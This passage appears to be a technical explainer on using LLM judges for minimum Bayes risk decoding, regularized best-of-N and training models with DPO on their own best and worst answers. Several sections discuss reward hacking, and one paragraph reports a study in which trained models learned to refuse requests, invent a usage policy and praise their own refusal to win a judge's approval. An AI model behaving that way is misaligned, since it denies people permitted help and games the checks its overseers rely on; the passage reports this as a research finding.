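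A judge can also do without a reference if it works out the task itself. After the MBR paper, Kim and Wu took up this idea with another group in *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025). They used reasoning models, which write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, to judge solutions to problems in mathematics, code and science. They compared these models with direct evaluators, which output a score without written reasoning.

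Their most successful method judges each solution both as a whole and step by step:

1. A language model splits the solution into steps, about ten on average.
2. The judge reasons about each step and outputs 1 if it is correct or 0 if it isn't.
3. The program turns the probabilities of 1 and 0 into a score between 0 and 1, and combines the scores of all the steps.
4. The judge also scores the whole solution in the same way, and the final score is the average of the two results.

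Wu, Kim and colleagues tested the judges with three answering models on seven benchmarks. A single sampled solution was correct 38.2% of the time on average. Choosing from eight solutions with a 32-billion-parameter reasoning judge raised this to 52.0%. The best direct evaluator, with 72 billion parameters, reached 48.2% with eight solutions and 50.6% with 64. The reasoning judge's 1.4-point lead over the higher of these scores is small, and the team gives a 96% confidence interval of 47.6 to 55.6 for a repeat of its test with eight solutions. Some reasoning judges scored below the best direct evaluators. The 7B version reached 50.1%, and the 32B version reached 50.3% when it judged only the steps.

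Eight solutions with about ten steps each require nearly 90 long judgements, so this method, like MBR, uses much of its computation for judging. Unlike MBR, it uses that computation to check each solution more carefully rather than compare it with others. Its scores are continuous, so ties are also less of a problem. The experiment compared judges within best-of-N, on problems with answers that a program could check, so it doesn't show whether a reasoning judge would beat MBR on open-ended requests. But it weakens the case for using MBR to make up for poor reference-free judging, since that may be less necessary with newer judges.

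Prometheus 2 did much worse in the same test. When its smaller version judged solutions without a reference, accuracy rose to 41.7% with eight solutions, then fell to 39.7% with 64. A larger pool contains more good solutions, but also more wrong ones that the judge scores highly. Researchers call this problem over-optimisation, or reward hacking when a system exploits faults in its scoring rule.

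### Using agreement to restrain a reward model

Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2025), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, used MBR to reduce reward hacking. Their method picks the answer y with the highest value of

R(x, y) + β × (1/N) × [U(y, y₁) + … + U(y, y_N)]

The combined score adds R, the reward model's score for the answer to request x, to the MBR average multiplied by a weight β. Choosing the answer with the highest combined score is best-of-N when β = 0 and MBR when β is very large. In the invented example of the Paris plans, the judge alone gave B a 4 and D, the plan with the Uffizi, a 5. Their MBR averages were 4.00 and 2.33, so B wins if 4 + 4.00β is greater than 5 + 2.33β, which requires β to be above about 0.6.

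The MBR term restrains the choice by keeping it close to what the model usually writes. The Wasserstein distance makes this exact. It is the least total cost of moving probability to turn one distribution into another. Always returning y puts all the probability on y, so the only way to match the N samples is to move 1/N of it to each. If the cost of moving probability from y to y' is −U(y, y'), the total cost is the negative of the MBR average. The answer with the highest average utility is therefore the one closest to the samples.

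Jinnai and colleagues drew up to 128 answers per request from two models and used three fairly weak reward models to choose among them. The rank correlations between these reward models and Eurus, the stronger reward model used for grading, ranged from 0.32 to 0.40. On requests for general help and on two sets of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, the combined method beat both best-of-N and MBR in most settings.

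The comparison somewhat favours the combined method, because the team chose β using Eurus's scores on a separate set of requests, and neither best-of-N nor MBR used those scores. The best β varied from 0.05 to 20, depending on the reward model and the data, though about ten examples were enough to find a useful value. The result supports treating agreement and individual quality as separate evidence. But U was the similarity between embeddings, not the score of an LLM judge, so the result doesn't show how much agreement would add to a strong judge.

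### When agreement misleads

A choice close to the model's usual answers is good only if those answers are good. A frequent mistake increases the distance between the model's answers and people's. In the bound that Ichihara and colleagues proved, more samples don't reduce that distance.

Drawing more samples can make a wrong answer more likely to be chosen if the model gives that answer most of the time. Suppose a model gives the right date for an event 40% of the time and the same wrong date 60% of the time. A majority vote over 30 samples is then right only about 14% of the time, if a coin toss settles ties. An LLM judge that can identify the right date can still favor it over the majority's answer, but a prompt that presents every reference as an expert's best answer makes this harder.

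Comparison can also fail when correct answers are rare. If 3 of 30 solutions to a hard problem are correct, choosing the solution that agrees most with the others can still find a correct one when the other 27 are all wrong in different ways, but not when ten of the 27 share a mistake. A judge that can check each solution on its own needs only one correct solution in the pool. The advantage of comparison over individual scoring therefore depends on whether the answering model is usually right and whether the judge can recognise a right answer.

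Agreement can also mislead when every answer is good, as in the router example of Eikema and colleagues, where MBR chose an answer that mixed repair steps with an email. They illustrate the problem using points on a line. If four samples lie at 0 and six at 10, the point with the lowest average squared distance is 6, where there are no samples. A utility that ignores distant points would pick 10, the centre of the larger group. Something similar happens with text when one of the samples is a compromise.

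The problem affects the whole ranking as well as the winner. In their sets of answers with different forms, they ranked the answers of one form twice, first by comparing them with every sample and then by comparing them only with answers of the same form. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.08 with BERTScore and 0.14 with BLEURT. Including answers of other forms changed most of the order among the lists or the tables, although the winner was still the best of its own form in over a third of cases. An LLM judge may be less sensitive to form than these metrics, but an instruction to reward shared style would make it more sensitive.

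Shi and colleagues tried one possible remedy, a prompt that showed the judge three references and asked it to credit an answer for its best match with any one of them. Accuracy averaged 74.8% on four datasets, compared with 78.2% for their explicit instructions with a single reference and 78.9% for separate judgements followed by a vote. The prompts differed in other ways, so this doesn't rule out the idea, but it suggests that judges don't use several references well at once.

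### The limits of a small judge

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that agreement may not identify the best answer and that stronger reference-free judges could match or beat judges that use references. They also warn of reward hacking, in which a judge selects answers that do well on the benchmarks but are actually worse. They consider their small human study evidence against this in their own experiments, but not in other settings.

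Their other concern is the size of the judge. The 7B Prometheus 2 improved the answers of 70B models, but they expect weak judges to stop being useful for very strong models and very complex tasks. They didn't test where this happens, though the later results on mathematics and code give some idea of where it might. With 64 solutions to choose from, choosing with the smaller Prometheus 2 was only 1.5 points better than taking a single solution, and choosing with the larger one reached 40.8%, only 2.6 points better. Those judges had no references. Sampled references might have helped, but most of them would have been wrong on problems that the answering model usually gets wrong.

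## Training the model on its own best and worst answers

MBR decoding repeats its extra work for every request. The number of judge calls grows with the square of the number of answers, so going from 12 answers to 30 takes 2.5 times as much sampling but 6.25 times as much judging. When Wu and colleagues timed 7-billion-parameter models on two A100 GPUs, with 12 answers per request, judging accounted for most of the extra time. In another test, the 70B Llama-3 both wrote and judged the answers to 100 AlpacaEval requests, taking an average of 59.3 seconds per final answer. Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them together, only reduced this to 52.9 seconds.

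The team therefore ran MBR in advance on a fixed set of prompts and trained the model on the results. They call this MBR distillation. The trained model then answers new requests with greedy decoding, without a judge.

### From ranked answers to a trained model

The method comes from machine translation. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, sampled translations from a model, ranked them by MBR with the metric BLEURT, and trained the model to prefer the higher-ranked ones. They tested it on BLOOMZ, a multilingual model with 7.1 billion parameters. For Chinese news translated into English, training raised the BLEURT score of beam search from 59.6 to 62.3, almost as high as the untrained model's score using MBR with 32 samples (62.5). The score on COMET, a metric not used in the ranking, rose from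 76.5 to 77.9.

Wu and colleagues applied the method to open-ended requests. They started from the base versions of Llama-2 7B and 13B, which Meta had not trained to follow instructions, so that they could control all of that training themselves. The procedure was:

1. Use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train the base model to reproduce the answers in 3,000 examples from UltraChat, a set of conversations created with GPT-3.5-Turbo. The team used only the first exchange of each conversation.
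2. Sample 12 answers to each of 3,000 new UltraChat prompts, and score them by MBR with the smaller Prometheus 2.
3. For each prompt, keep the answers with the highest and lowest average scores as a pair.
4. Train the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 twice, each time with 3,000 fresh prompts and the model from the previous round.

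The three rounds of training need 9,000 × 12² = 1,296,000 judge calls for each model. MBR decoding with 30 answers would make that many calls in 1,440 requests, so training needs fewer judge calls for a model that answers many thousands of requests.

The judge is least likely to misorder a pair made up of the best and worst answers, because two answers next to each other in the ranking may differ only by noise. Yang and colleagues tried training on every pair of neighbours instead. With 32 translations per sentence, this gave a BLEURT score of 60.4, compared with 63.9 for best-and-worst pairs. Wu and colleagues tried one alternative on the 7B model, pairing the middle answer with both the best and the worst. After three rounds, the result was the same on AlpacaEval and slightly lower on MT-Bench.

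### The DPO loss

Let π(y | x) be the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x, and π₀(y | x) the probability from a frozen copy of the model as it was before training. For a best answer y⁺ and a worst answer y⁻, the loss is

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − log(π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x))])

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The first logarithm measures how much more likely the best answer has become since the start of training, and the second does the same for the worst answer. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss over all the pairs.

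At the start, the two copies are identical, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is −log(0.5), or 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the best answer and halves that of the worst, the expression in square brackets becomes log 4, or 1.39. With β = 0.1, the value Wu and colleagues used, the loss falls to 0.63.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms, so it can fall even if both answers become less likely, as long as the worst answer's logarithm falls by more. It also doesn't depend on how far apart the judge's scores are, so a pair with averages of 4.5 and 2.0 counts as much as one with 3.9 and 3.8.

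A smaller β lets the model move further from its starting point before the loss levels off. Yang and colleagues showed that this can raise the score used for ranking while making the output worse. They tested BLOOMZ-mt, a version of BLOOMZ with extra training in translation. With β = 0.1, its BLEURT score rose from 60.3 to 64.5, but COMET fell from 77.0 to 71.3 and BLEU from 16.4 to 9.9. The model had begun to repeat itself, which BLEURT did not penalise enough. With β = 0.7, BLEURT still rose to 63.3, COMET improved slightly and BLEU stayed the same. The right β depends on the model and the data, so 0.1 was not necessarily too low for Wu and colleagues.

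### Does training match MBR decoding?

| Model and decoding | AlpacaEval, 7B | AlpacaEval, 13B | MT-Bench, 7B | MT-Bench, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, greedy | 5.18 | 8.24 | 5.43 | 5.85 |
| Starting model, MBR with 30 answers | 9.99 | 13.6 | 5.78 | 6.31 |
| SFT on 12,000 UltraChat examples, greedy | 6.35 | 9.40 | 5.55 | 6.26 |
| Three rounds of DPO, best-of-N pairs, greedy | 6.40 | 12.8 | 5.88 | 6.56 |
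| Three rounds of DPO, MBR pairs, greedy | 8.86 | 15.3 | 6.14 | 6.75 |

*AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates in per cent, corrected for length, and MT-Bench scores for the opening questions only. The starting model is the one after step 1.*

Wu and colleagues' claim that training matches MBR decoding holds for the 13B model on both tests and for the 7B model on MT-Bench. On AlpacaEval, training gave the 7B model about three quarters of the gain that MBR decoding did.

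Training can produce better answers than MBR decoding because MBR can only choose among the starting model's answers. In the second and third rounds of training, the candidates came from an already improved model. The 13B model's AlpacaEval score rose from 8.24 to 10.8, 13.9 and then 15.3 over the three rounds, and the 7B model's score also rose each round. MT-Bench scores hardly changed in the last round.

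By the end of training, the models trained on MBR pairs scored higher on all four measures than those trained on best-of-N pairs, although the judge and the training procedure were the same. After one round, however, the 7B model's AlpacaEval score was slightly lower with MBR pairs (5.68) than with best-of-N pairs (5.78).

The team also trained models by SFT on 12,000 UltraChat examples, as many prompts as the DPO procedure used. These models scored lower than the ones trained on MBR pairs, so the gains didn't come just from seeing more prompts. But all these models were weak by the standards of the time. With greedy decoding, Meta's chat versions of Llama-2 scored 14.4 and 19.0 on AlpacaEval, more than the trained 7B and 13B models. The starting models had been trained on only 3,000 examples, which left a lot of room for improvement, so a well-trained model might gain less.

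### Why the worst answer matters

In another experiment, Wu and colleagues used SFT instead of DPO in all three rounds, training the 7B model to reproduce only the answer that MBR ranked highest. Its AlpacaEval score rose from 5.18 to 6.48, compared with 8.86 for DPO, and its MT-Bench score rose only from 5.43 to 5.51. The researchers attribute the difference to the contrast DPO provides between a good answer and a bad one.

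Contrasting the best and worst answers may help because of how the two loss functions treat the text those answers share. The model can already write the best of its 12 answers, which has much of the same content and wording as the other 11. SFT trains the model to reproduce all of that answer, including the parts that are no better than in the worst one. In DPO, what the best and worst answers share tends to cancel out, so training focuses more on their differences. The two methods also used different learning rates and numbers of passes through the data, which may explain part of the gap in results.

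The choice of judge mattered even more in training than in decoding. ROUGE could help to select a sound answer from a list, but training a model towards the most typical wording barely improved it when the team repeated the DPO rounds with pairs ranked by ROUGE-1. Their table of results appears to swap the AlpacaEval scores for the 13B model with the MT-Bench scores for the 7B model, because it shows a 7B model scoring up to 9.01 on MT-Bench, higher than the 70B Llama-3. With those columns exchanged, AlpacaEval went from 5.18 to 5.42 for the 7B model and from 8.24 to 8.31 for the 13B model, and both scores were lower after the third round than after the second.

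### Longer answers, but no better at mathematics

Answers grew longer with each round of DPO on MBR pairs, but only slightly with best-of-N pairs or SFT. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the model learning to give more detail, which the Prometheus rubric rewards. Length may explain some of the advantage of MBR pairs on MT-Bench, where scores aren't corrected for it. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025), human evaluators found that models trained with one of the paper's reward models wrote overly long answers, which had probably inflated their scores from an LLM judge. Longer answers also take longer to generate, so the trained model is somewhat slower than the starting model, though much faster than MBR decoding.

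The trained models improved on most kinds of AlpacaEval request, more on writing tasks than on reasoning tasks. In mathematics, the 7B model did not improve and the 13B model got worse. The team attributed this to the training prompts. When GPT-4o sorted 1,000 of them by type, 0.1% were mathematics and 0.1% were puzzles, which would be about nine of each among the 9,000 prompts used for DPO. With so few examples, we can't tell from this experiment whether MBR pairs would teach mathematics.

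The training did little harm to other abilities. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, the 7B model scored 47.2 before and 47.3 after, and the 13B model stayed at 56.1. Scores on two tests of science questions and common sense changed by at most 0.3 points. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the 7B model gained 1.0 point and the 13B model lost 1.0.

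### The human study

To check GPT-4o's grades, Wu and colleagues asked four volunteers to compare answers to AlpacaEval requests. Each volunteer saw 60 pairs in random order and chose the better answer or rated the two equal. The study covered four comparisons of 60 pairs each.

| Comparison | Wins | Draws | Losses | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBR against greedy decoding, Llama-2 70B | 18 | 32 | 10 | 0.19 |
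| Best-of-N against greedy decoding, Llama-2 70B | 13 | 36 | 11 | 0.84 |
| 13B model trained on MBR pairs against its starting model | 28 | 26 | 6 | 0.0002 |
| 13B model trained on best-of-N pairs against its starting model | 20 | 33 | 7 | 0.02 |

*Counts follow from the published percentages. The p-values are from two-sided sign tests calculated here, not by Wu and colleagues.*

A sign test ignores the draws and calculates how often a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed. For MBR decoding's 18 wins and 10 losses, that is about one time in five, so the result is weak evidence that people prefer its answers. The evidence for the trained 13B model is much stronger, because a coin would produce a split at least as uneven as 28 to 6 only about twice in 10,000 tries.

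The volunteers never directly compared the model trained on MBR pairs with the one trained on best-of-N pairs. The MBR model won more often, but a chi-squared test on the two sets of counts gives a p-value of about 0.33, so the difference could easily be chance. The evidence that MBR pairs are better therefore comes almost entirely from GPT-4o's grades.

Wu and colleagues write that the study rules out reward hacking in their experiments. The worst case would be that GPT-4o's scores rose while people found the answers worse, and the study does make that very unlikely for the trained 13B model. But it can't show how much of the rise reflects real improvement. The volunteers may also have liked longer answers, and a quick comparison can miss factual mistakes. For MBR decoding, the numbers are too small to rule out much, and the study didn't include the 7B or Llama-3 models.

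Later work shows why a second LLM judge is not enough of a check. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained models by reinforcement learning on scores from small judges and had a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, grade the results. With judges that gave a score without reasoning first, the training scores kept rising while the stronger model's grades began to fall. With reasoning judges, both rose because the trained model had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and add an assessment calling the refusal appropriate. In the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests, a Llama-3.1-8B model trained this way won about 90% of comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash, with GPT-4.1 as the grader.

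Human readers would notice such answers at once, and Wu and colleagues' volunteers would be unlikely to have preferred them. The model also had fewer chances to find faults in the judge during the MBR experiment, because it sampled fresh answers in only three rounds, whereas reinforcement learning samples them throughout training. Training for more rounds would require new human checks.

### Where the supervision comes from

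In the slides for their ICLR presentation, *Better Instruction-Following with Minimum Bayes Risk*, Wu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) describe training "without human-generated labels or preferences". This is accurate for the DPO rounds, in which no person wrote or ranked an answer. The paper's claim of training "without access to external labels" is harder to defend. The model in training wrote the answers, but Prometheus 2 judged them, and it had learned to grade from feedback written by GPT-4. The starting model had also been trained on GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to learn to follow instructions. MBR distillation therefore passes on some of what larger models had already learned, including their preferences.

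In another experiment, which came closer to self-supervision, the team trained a Llama-3-8B model on pairs chosen by a judge of the same size. The model's MT-Bench score rose from 6.70 to 7.52. The judge was Meta's instruction-tuned version of Llama-3-8B, which had far more training in following instructions than the model it judged. So the method doesn't need a specialist or larger judge, but the experiment leaves open whether a model can improve this much using only its own judgement.

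Shi and colleagues tested how much seeing a stronger model's answers helps a model judge its own. They had DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, write reference answers to 60,000 instructions, at a cost of about $40. They then trained two smaller models on these answers with SFT. Next, each model wrote five answers per instruction, compared every pair as its own judge, and was trained with DPO on the best and worst. They ran this second stage with and without showing the judge DeepSeek-V3's answer.

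| Training | AlpacaEval, Llama-3-8B | Arena-Hard, Llama-3-8B | AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5-7B | Arena-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
| SFT on DeepSeek-V3's answers | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Then DPO, judging itself without references | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Then DPO, judging itself with references | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| Then DPO, with the reward model ArmoRM | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

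*Scores in per cent. Both models had already been through instruction training.*

The AlpacaEval scores aren't comparable with those of Wu and colleagues, who used GPT-4o as the grader instead of GPT-4 Turbo. Within the experiment, references improved self-judging in all four cases, though the 2.3-point gain for Qwen2.5-7B on Arena-Hard is within the margin of error. Self-judging with references also did about as well as or better than ArmoRM, a purpose-built reward model.

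The version without references resembles MBR in that it scores each answer by its average result against the other sampled answers. It gained 13.6 points over SFT for Llama-3-8B on AlpacaEval, and adding reference answers from a stronger model gained another 5.6. Comparing samples therefore produced much of the improvement, but the stronger model's answers still contained information that the samples lacked.

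SFT also worked far better here than in the MBR experiment, more than doubling Llama-3-8B's AlpacaEval score. This is probably because the answers came from a much better model, and a model can learn less from copying the best of its own answers.

Shi and colleagues repeated the Llama-3-8B experiment with references from GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model than DeepSeek-V3. With these references, SFT raised the AlpacaEval score only to 28.7. Adding the references to self-judging raised the AlpacaEval score only from 42.6 to 44.4, but raised the Arena-Hard score from 41.7 to 58.3. These gains differ so much that the value of a mediocre reference in training remains unclear. With DeepSeek-V3's references, both models gained substantially in coding and mathematics, where the judge can check answers against a correct solution.
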